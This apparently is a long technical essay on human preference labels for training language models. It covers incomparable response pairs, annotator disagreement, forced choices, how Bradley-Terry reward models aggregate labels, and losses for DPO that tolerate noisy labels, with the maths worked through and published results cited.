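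Incomparable pairs also occur among long expert answers. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared literature reviews within their own fields on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. In one pair, on measuring the performance of medical image analysis, the first draft covered more metrics and tied them to clinical risks, while the second organised its metrics better. The expert preferred the second on structure and the first on everything else, including overall usefulness. In another pair, on the brain's dopamine system, the draft with the better structure again lost on every other criterion and overall. Both pairs are incomparable under Pareto dominance, but both experts still named a winner.

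Counts of conflicts can also be too low, because labellers can't report a conflict over something the form doesn't ask about, such as tone or length. A careless verdict on one criterion can create a false conflict or hide a real one. So the 10.2% is best read as the share of pairs with a conflict among four particular criteria, and the annotators could rank some of those pairs anyway.

### When programs do the checking

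Automatic checks avoid the labeller's judgement altogether. Yamashita and colleagues, whose training method uses only the comparisons that dominance settles, report how often it settles any. They sampled groups of responses to the same prompt and ran each response through that prompt's verifiers. IFM5 prompts have one to five requirements on content or format, and MulDimIF prompts have one to eight. MathIF prompts combine a mathematics question with one to three such requirements, and the correctness of the answer counts as a further check. These are the results for the models before the new training:

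| | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in each group | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Groups where all responses had identical results | 52.1% | 25.1% | 23.5% |
| Groups where some response dominated another | 47.7% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Groups where two responses conflicted | 9.1% | 31.3% | 30.6% |

A group counts as conflicting even if only one of its pairs conflicts, and a group of 16 contains 120 pairs. The share of conflicting pairs therefore can't exceed the share of conflicting groups, which puts it below 10% on IFM5 and below a third on the other two.

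Dominance didn't order most of the remaining pairs either. Early in training, a group with any dominance had on average 43 ordered pairs out of 120 on IFM5 and MulDimIF, and 14 out of 28 on MathIF. Across all groups, dominance ordered very roughly 17% of pairs on IFM5, 27% on MulDimIF and 38% on MathIF. In most of the unordered pairs, the two responses passed exactly the same checks.

The conflict rates are lower than the coin-toss table might suggest, for at least two reasons. Some prompts have only one requirement, so no conflict is possible. All the responses in a group also come from one model, so a requirement that is easy for one response is usually easy for the rest. Training on the checks strengthened this effect. Afterwards, the share of groups with a conflict was 2.7% on IFM5, 0.5% on MulDimIF and 11.8% on MathIF, largely because far more groups had identical results. Responses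 with identical results passed the same checks, but one may still be clearer and the other more thorough, a difference that no verifier in these experiments would detect.

### Disagreement between labellers

Most preference datasets do not contain separate judgments for each criterion. Some have several labellers per pair, but disagreement between labellers does not necessarily mean that the two responses are incomparable.

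Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had been published only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator chose a tie or a slight preference. This was the case for 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

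Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
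| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in people's preferences, not from labelling mistakes. In one of their examples, two responses answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. If the annotators split, the votes alone don't show whether their tastes differ or each of them was undecided.

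The strength of the preferences helps a little in explaining why annotators disagree. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and at least one other significantly preferred the second. These annotators were probably not undecided. More likely, their tastes differed or only some of them caught an error. Milder disagreements could come from undecided annotators, but they could also come from carelessness.

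The "errors" row comes closest to the example of an accurate but incomplete summary against a complete but inaccurate one. Even there, Zhang and colleagues give two explanations, that annotators miss errors and that they differ on how much an error matters. Only the second involves weighing criteria. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, adds other possible causes, including poor data, unclear instructions and the design of the labelling interface. We can't determine from a low agreement rate which of these causes produced it.

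High agreement doesn't rule out conflicts between criteria. Experts who weigh conflicting criteria similarly can still agree on a winner. In Zhao and colleagues' study, pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness but only 56% of the time on support for claims and on research suggestions. An overall verdict was also easier because the drafts differed a great deal in quality, with human drafts beating AI drafts in 77% of the decisive comparisons.

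Cycles in a single judge's choices are another unreliable sign of incomparability. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly forced seven language models to choose within every pair of 50 items. The choices formed more cycles than one ranking plus random noise could explain. This was true for jokes and moral dilemmas, but also for the populations of American cities, which have a correct order. For many of the models, a mixture of several complete rankings predicted the choices better than one ranking did. That resembles the jury picture of an undecided person, but a model that switches between rankings would produce such cycles even where nothing is incomparable.

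### Ties and "both are bad"

On Chatbot Arena, the public site where people compare responses from two anonymous models, voters can choose either response, a tie or "both are bad". Voters who find the two responses incomparable have no option for that and might choose any of these.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws make up 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from the site. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Both models presumably gave the same correct answer to many of these prompts, so the responses were about equally good. Voters were more likely than usual to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts, where criteria may conflict more often.

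*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a lower rate: across pairs of models, a median of 11.4% of votes were ties. The median rose to 21.1% for models that were nearly level on the decisive votes, which again suggests that ties reflect nearly equal responses. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between draws and how close the models' ratings were. The two results could differ because of how each study treats "both are bad" votes. Neither study gives a reason to read draws as incomparability.

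Voters can choose "both are bad" when each response has a fault, but their use of the button depends on how demanding they are, and any incomparable pairs among those votes can't be separated from the rest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes, of which 17.1% were "both are bad". For fourteen pairs of models that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The models never changed during the period, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady during 2024. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to voters' standards. They argue that people press the button when even the better response falls below what they will accept, so a "both are bad" pair can still have a clear winner.

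The tie rate for the same responses depends heavily on the judging method. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different scores. It declared a tie in 3.9% of the pairs when it saw both responses together and could choose either one or a tie.

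## What does a forced choice put into the training data?

When a labelling form requires a winner, the dataset records an incomparable pair as a prompt, a winner and a loser, so it looks like every other pair. The label's effect on the model depends on how the labeller chose. Some labellers pick at random, and their picks average out to an even split. Others favour whichever criterion matters most to them at that moment, or go by something that has little to do with quality, such as which response is longer or came first. If these choices are habitual, they don't average out, and a reward model can learn the habit and apply it to every response it scores.

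### How people choose when they can't decide

*Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974) tested whether people choose at random when they are undecided. In one experiment, 101 students adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good overall. Each option was better in one respect. For example, one typist was faster and the other more accurate, or one gift held more cash and the other more valuable coupons. The students then had to choose between the two. On average, 78% took the option that was better on the criterion they rated as more important, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. A week later, 80% made the same choice again.

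The tendency was weaker when the two criteria mattered about equally. It was 88% for the gifts and 64% for athletes described by their chin-ups and sit-ups.

The students might have matched the pairs badly, so Slovic also told 11 colleagues to assume that two typists, one faster and one neater, were exactly equal overall. Ten chose the neater typist. Slovic then interviewed six more people and kept insisting that the typists were equal. Five still chose the neater one, and the sixth suggested tossing a coin. Slovic attributes these choices to people wanting a choice they can easily justify.

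These participants had judged the options equal, not incomparable, and none of the options was text. But they faced the same kind of conflict as a labeller choosing between the accurate summary A and the complete summary B. If labellers have the same habit, those who care most about accuracy will mostly pick A over B and C over B, even if they would have left both pairs unranked.

Other evidence points to more randomness. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to compare simple gambles and let them answer that the two were equal or that they didn't know which they preferred. In the main sample, 39% said they didn't know at least once, though in only about 3% of all comparisons. When the same people had to pick one of the same gambles, their choices violated transitivity far more often, and the pairs they had earlier called equal or left undecided explained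 about a third of the violations. 95% of them also reversed at least one preference they had stated when they were free not to choose. These reversals were most common on the questions where other participants had said they didn't know.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well when the decisions are this simple, and they expect more inconsistency when decisions are complex. In a separate treatment, the share of "don't know" answers rose to about half for two gambles with unknown amounts and awkward arithmetic, although missing information must explain much of the increase.

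Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in feedback for language models. Their paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, covers two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where the same person scored the same prompt and response at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report. One annotator gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

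They classed another 32% as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the answer could look balanced or evasive. Constructed preferences come close to incomparability, because the verdict depends on which criterion the labeller happens to think of. But all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the percentages don't show how common constructed preferences are among labels in general. People also scored each response on its own, so nobody had to choose between two.

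In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, perhaps partly because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results are a reason not to assume that unstable judgements cancel out.

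AI labellers don't necessarily choose at random either. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often decline to choose, especially in difficult moral dilemmas, and may state that they are picking at random. But earlier studies found that models' choices shift with the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question, so Chawla and colleagues varied all three.

Order and length have different effects on training. A reward model scores each response separately, without information about their order. If the developer shuffles the responses, a labeller who always picks the first one when undecided produces effectively random labels in those cases. If responses from one system always come first, the same habit trains the reward model to score that system's style higher. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of choosing by length, because the reward model can detect length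 from the text.

The evidence that length settles undecided cases is weaker. Length and level of detail were the most common cause of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, but some of those annotators may simply have preferred a longer or shorter answer.

Asking labellers the same question twice catches random picks but misses habits. Most of Slovic's students would have passed such a check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable. A developer who keeps only the consistent labels may therefore still train on these habits.

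### Three summaries and unlimited labels

Even purely random picks distort the scores. Suppose labellers choose A over C 95% of the time and split 50/50 on A versus B and on B versus C. Suppose also that they compare each pair equally often and that we have unlimited labels.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these percentages. If A and C each have even odds against B, the model requires even odds between A and C, but in the labels those odds are 19 to 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of their numbers.

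Training therefore settles for the closest fit. Write $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ for the scores. The loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}=&-0.95\log\sigma(s_A-s_C)-0.05\log\sigma(s_C-s_A)\\&-0.5\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)-0.5\log\sigma(s_B-s_A)\\&-0.5\log\sigma(s_B-s_C)-0.5\log\sigma(s_C-s_B)\end{aligned}$$

At the minimum, a small change in any score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_A$ to zero gives

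$$\sigma(s_A-s_B)+\sigma(s_A-s_C)=0.5+0.95=1.45$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A in one comparison with each rival, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The same condition for B is

$$\sigma(s_B-s_A)+\sigma(s_B-s_C)=1$$

which holds only if B's score lies exactly halfway between the other two. Call the distance from B to either neighbour $d$. Then

$$\sigma(d)+\sigma(2d)=1.45$$

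and the solution is $d\approx0.66$.

| Comparison | Share of labels | Probability in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 95% | 79% |
| A over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over C | 50% | 66% |

Each probability is off by 16 percentage points. Fitting the labels on A and C alone would put their scores $\log 19\approx2.94$ apart, but the best fit to all the labels puts them 1.33 apart. So the labels on B weaken the one comparison based on the criteria and create two preferences that no labeller expressed.

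Collecting more labels doesn't help. The best scores depend only on the proportions, and extra labels just bring the proportions closer to 95%, 50% and 50%. Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $p_{ij}$ is the true share of labels for response $i$ over response $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons spent on that pair, then with unlimited data the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{constant}+\sum_{\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

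where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one. Training finds the Bradley-Terry scores with the smallest weighted total. If the model can fit the data, that total is zero and the scores recover the true probabilities. Otherwise the result also depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare:

| Labels on A and C for each label on either pair with B | Distance $d$ | A over C | A over B |
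|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 57% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 79% | 66% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 92% | 78% |

Collecting more labels on the clear pair, A and C, brings the estimated preference for A over C closer to the truth, but it also pushes A and B further apart, because B stays midway between A and C.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. When the Bradley-Terry model was correct, increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the model was wrong, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the scores kept approaching the best available fit. They also show that the model is appropriate when winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources, but warn that it may not be when the winning response is an edited version of the losing one, as A is of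 C.

Labellers' habits lead to different scores. Suppose labellers who can't decide favour accuracy 78% of the time, the rate at which Slovic's students followed their more important criterion. Or suppose they favour the longer summary (here B, because of the extra clause) 78% of the time. In both cases, the labels on A and C stay as they were.

| How labellers settle pairs with B | A over B | C over B | Ranking by fitted score |
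|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | A, B, C |
| Usually by accuracy | 78% | 78% | A, C, B |
| Usually by length | 22% | 22% | B, A, C |

These are the three linear extensions of the partial order, and how the labellers break deadlocks determines which one training produces. Even the random picks produce a definite ranking, with B in the middle.

### Labellers as voters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove which ranking comes out in general. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It might be the labeller's identity, the criterion they had in mind, or a passing lapse in judgement. If the developer draws pairs uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses and has unlimited labels, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by their Borda count:

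$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'}P(y\succ y')$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, and the comparison of a response with itself counts as one half. A response's Borda count is therefore its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the set, which is 0.65 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.35 for C. Borda count is also a well-known voting rule, so training in effect counts each label as a vote.

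A 50/50 split can also come from people with clear but opposing preferences. Suppose half the labellers put accuracy first and rank the summaries A, C, B. The other half put completeness first, use format to decide between A and C, and rank them B, A, C. Everyone prefers A to C, and both pairs with B split evenly. Apart from the occasional slip on A and C, these labels are the same as labels from people who flip coins over B. The reward model gives B a middle score in both cases, although nobody in the divided group ranks it there.

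The Borda count of a response also depends on which other responses the developer sampled. Suppose the developer adds a summary D, which has B's text in a paragraph instead of bullet points. B beats D in 95% of labels, while D splits evenly with A and C. A and B now have equal Borda counts. Adding a second summary like D would put B ahead of A, although no labeller has changed their mind about A and B. When neither of two responses wins the direct comparison, the number of worse versions of each in the sample can decide which gets the higher score.

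Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks responses by their average value across labellers in one case, when the hidden context shifts the value of every response by independent random amounts from the same well-behaved distribution. Differences in how labellers weigh criteria don't produce independent shifts. A labeller who cares more about accuracy values both A and C more highly, while B's value stays the same.

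They illustrate the failure with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant benefit greatly from the information. If the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%, its average value is +1.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. A comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. They prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value when context, such as the user's family income, is hidden.

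A dataset from Anthropic contains hidden context of this kind. Its labellers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model is trained on all of them without any indication of which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, though nobody had decided that this was the right balance between the two criteria.

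### One label per pair

Real datasets typically have just one label per pair, not an unlimited number. If that label ranks B over A, the loss keeps pushing their scores apart. A large enough network can memorise the label and assign a probability near 1 to B being better, even when unlimited labels would have led it to score A slightly higher. Developers can keep the gap finite by penalising large scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in their analysis, but the penalty is the same whether the annotator chose at random or had good reason to prefer B.

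Memorising isn't inevitable. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model has to predict scores from features of the text, because there are too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for every response. Suppose the dataset contains a thousand prompts, each with one accurate but incomplete response and one complete but inaccurate response. If labellers pick at random and the model relies on general features such as accuracy, the labels split roughly 500 to 500 on those features, and the problem becomes much like the one with unlimited labels. If the model relies on incidental wording, it can fit each of the thousand random choices separately. Most training runs probably involve some of both. If the labellers instead share a habit, the model can learn it from the general features, even with one label per pair.

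If each pair among A, B and C gets a single label, the three labels can also form a cycle, in which each summary wins once and loses once. The best fit then gives all three the same score, which erases the comparison that holds.

### Why "noisy labels" is the wrong description

Researchers often treat bad labels as true labels that someone flipped by mistake. In the simplest version, one response is really better, and the label names the other one with probability $\varepsilon$:

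$$P(\text{label says } y_1\succ y_2)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if } y_1 \text{ is better}\\ \varepsilon & \text{if } y_2 \text{ is better}\end{cases}$$

This describes A and C well, with $\varepsilon=0.05$. For A and B, neither line applies. We can match the even split by setting $\varepsilon=0.5$, but then both lines give the same probability, so the labels carry no information about the supposed truth.

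Using one flip rate for the whole dataset makes things worse. Suppose 30% of pairs are coin flips and labellers make mistakes on 5% of the rest. Anyone who assumes that every pair has a true winner will count half the coin flips as mistakes and arrive at an average rate of

$$0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.05=18.5\%$$

A correction based on that rate trusts the labels on A and C too little and the labels on A and B too much.

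The flipped-label model also leads developers to the wrong remedy, which is to collect several labels and take the majority. That works for A and C. But if five labellers flip coins over A and B, there is always a majority, and 37.5% of the time it is at least four to one. The developer would take that as strong evidence that one response is better. If the labellers share a habit, the majority will be larger, and collecting more labels will make the result look more certain.

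Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all this, for example by giving each annotator or item its own parameters. They agree that such models exist, but argue that an absent preference, a preference that depends on framing and a faulty question each need different treatment. They also concede that if an annotator picks one response in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. That seems right if the annotator slightly prefers that response, but not if the 75% comes from a habit of choosing the longer response.

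Chawla and colleagues use a formula that does allow for choices without a true answer. With probability $\alpha$ the chooser flips a fair coin, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

This describes random picking better, but $\alpha$ is the same for every pair that a given ranking covers, so the formula can't single out A and B as the pair decided by a coin flip. It also can't fit the labels for the three summaries. Unless every choice is a pure guess, an even split on both pairs with B requires all three scores to be equal, which makes A and C even as well. The full model, which mixes several such rankings, can fit the labels, because half the choices can follow the ranking A, C, B and half can follow B, A, C.

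### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with labels it hasn't seen. On a pair that the labeller settled at random, no model can expect to agree more than half the time. If a share $q$ of the test pairs are coin flips and the model agrees with the label on a share $a$ of the rest, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a+\frac{q}{2}$$

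If 30% of the labels are coin flips and a model has 95% accuracy on the remaining pairs, its expected accuracy over all pairs is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 81.5\%$. A model that agreed with every label on the remaining pairs would reach 85%. The 30% is an assumption, because the counts of pairs with conflicting criteria include many that labellers can rank, and so don't give the share of coin flips.

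A score of 81.5% could come from a reward model that is excellent on the pairs that have a winner, or from a mediocre one on a test set where every pair has a winner. Improvement is also harder to detect, because raising accuracy on the rankable pairs from 95% to 98% adds only 2.1 points to the measured score, while the margin of error on a 1,000-pair test is about 2.4 points either way.

A reward model can exceed the ceiling by learning the labellers' habits. Suppose labellers settle the same 30% of pairs by choosing the longer response 80% of the time. A reward model that always chooses the longer response in these pairs agrees with 80% of their labels, and its measured accuracy rises to $0.665+0.24=90.5\%$. A developer who compares it with a model that hasn't learned this habit will choose the one that favours length, although it is no better at recognising a good response.

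A related problem affects the choice of AI judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies how to check these judges against human ratings when an item can have more than one correct rating. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

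## How much do such labels harm the trained model?

The direct way to measure the harm would be to train one model on forced picks between incomparable responses, train another without them, and compare the two. Researchers have mostly run an easier experiment, in which they randomly flip some labels so that the recorded winner becomes the loser, then measure how much worse the trained model gets.

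### Flipping labels on purpose

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early study of a small model, reports that 10 percentage points more noise can lower win rate by 30 points. This holds only for labels that are already close to random. The figure is widely cited, and several papers repeat it to motivate their own methods, including *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

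Gao and colleagues used DPO to train T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They used a larger reward model's scores as the ground truth, both to determine which response in each pair was better and to evaluate the trained model. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher than the response of the model before DPO.

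Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half the time at 45% noise but less than half at 50%, which means training had made it worse at that level.

Simple arithmetic explains the steep drop at the end. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by $1-2\varepsilon$ of the total. Going from 10% to 20% noise reduces that surplus by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of the remaining 20%.

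In later experiments with larger models, DPO was fairly tolerant of flipped labels, with one exception. Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets before training Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for Llama-3.2-3B in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, using 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Their results are in the last two rows below.

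| Model | Dataset | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
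| Llama-3.2-3B | Anthropic dialogues | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

*Win rates of models trained with DPO, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o-mini as judge. The opponents differ between rows, so only the changes along a row are comparable.*

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the score by less than 8 points in six of the eight rows. (The 90.6% is a published result for another team's model, so part of the drop in the first row may have other causes.) The drop was much larger for summaries. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because summarisation is a more objective task than dialogue. Longer training also made results worse. With 20% of the TL;DR labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three, as one would expect if the network gradually memorises individual wrong labels.

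*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for the tolerance. Im and Li model the data as two groups of examples that call for opposite answers. If the groups are well separated in the model's internal representations and there are enough labels, the error on new examples stays near zero until the noise gets close to 50%. If the groups overlap, the number of labels needed rises sharply. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that either fit a given persona or don't, so every example had a right answer.

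### What random flips leave out

A dataset with 20% random flips is statistically the same as one in which coin tosses decide 40% of the labels, because half the tosses come out right by chance. The last column of the table therefore corresponds to coin tosses on 80% of the pairs, and most of the models still lost only a few points. Forced picks between incomparable responses should do even less harm if labellers pick at random, because the coin tosses in the experiments replaced informative labels, while an incomparable pair has no correct label to replace.

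Labellers' habits are a different matter. Liang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, random flips move DPO's predicted probability for a pair by

$$2\varepsilon\,\left|\,p-\tfrac12\,\right|$$

where $p$ is the probability without flips. The flips shrink every preference towards even odds by the same proportion and leave the order alone. With 20% flips, the share of labels that favour summary A over C falls from 95% to 77%, and A still wins. A habit of choosing the longer summary, by contrast, moves B from the middle of the ranking to the top. None of these experiments imitates such a habit. Nishimori and colleagues mention labellers who favour one system's responses regardless of quality, but their own experiments flip labels uniformly. They also acknowledge that real labelling errors depend on the pair.

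The experiments also don't vary the number of incomparable pairs. The study by Gao and colleagues has none, because the larger reward model gives every response a score. Two of their three kinds of noise fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, and at the same overall rate these did about as much harm as flips spread evenly over all pairs. But pairs with similar scores are near-ties rather than incomparable. UltraFeedback, TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues contain real judgements, so they presumably include some incomparable pairs. Those pairs are in the data at every flip rate, including zero, so we can't measure their effect by comparing columns of the table.

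Gao and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in real data at roughly 20–40%, counting a label as wrong if it disagrees with a reference such as an expert's choice. These estimates have a related weakness, because they count an incomparable pair as noise whenever the labeller and the expert happen to pick different responses.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Researchers have designed many losses to reduce the damage from wrong labels. DPO computes a score for each response from the language model's own probabilities. Let $z$ be the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's, and let $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ be DPO's loss for one label.

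The simplest change is to soften the labels. Developers who expect a share $\varepsilon$ of labels to be wrong can treat the recorded winner as winning with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainty:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}(z)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a single label widens the gap only until the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance. This limits the damage from an arbitrary pick, although the model still learns a preference that no labeller had. The same limit applies to pairs with an obvious winner. Eric Mitchell proposed this version in 2023 as conservative DPO. Whether it helps seems to depend on the model and the data. With 40% of the labels flipped, Liang and colleagues found that it beat ordinary DPO for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR (43.0% against 35.2%) but did far worse for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback (58.9% against 82.7%).

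Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that softening pulls training away from the result that clean labels would give. Their loss subtracts the second term and rescales:

$$\ell_{\text{corr}}(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the truly better response leads by $z$. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which gives a loss of $\ell_{\text{corr}}(z)$, and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives $\ell_{\text{corr}}(-z)$. In the average, the terms with $\ell(-z)$ cancel:

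$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{corr}}(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{corr}}(-z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z)=\ell(z)$$

On average, then, training proceeds as if every label were right, but the result is less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The factor is 5 when 40% of labels are wrong.

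Now take a pair that labellers settle by tossing a coin. Each response wins half the time, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{corr}}(z)+\tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{corr}}(-z)=\tfrac12\,\ell(z)+\tfrac12\,\ell(-z)$$

This is exactly the average loss under ordinary DPO. The correction is supposed to recover a hidden winner, and here there isn't one. For an individual label it makes things worse. The gradient of DPO's loss raises the recorded winner and lowers the loser with weight $\sigma(-z)$, which fades as the gap grows. The corrected loss has the weight

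$$w_{\text{corr}}(z)=\sigma(-z)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and its second part never fades. When the scores are equal and $\varepsilon=0.2$, one label pushes with weight 0.83 instead of DPO's 0.50. Since most real pairs have just one label, the opposite label that would balance it usually doesn't exist.

The corrected loss has had mixed results even against artificial flips, which it was designed for. Chowdhury and colleagues report that it beat both DPO and softened labels on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues. Liang and colleagues found a clear gain for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with 40% flips (46.0% against 35.2% for DPO) but almost none for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Nishimori and colleagues found that it did no better than DPO even when given the true flip rate, which no developer knows.

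A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is the same constant for every $z$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$, for which the constant is 1. With this loss, the average loss on a pair labelled by coin toss is one half whatever the gap between the two scores, so the average gradient is zero. If labellers choose at random between B and each of the other summaries, the labels on B cancel out on average, and only the labels comparing A with C affect the scores. The effect is very close to leaving the incomparable pairs out.

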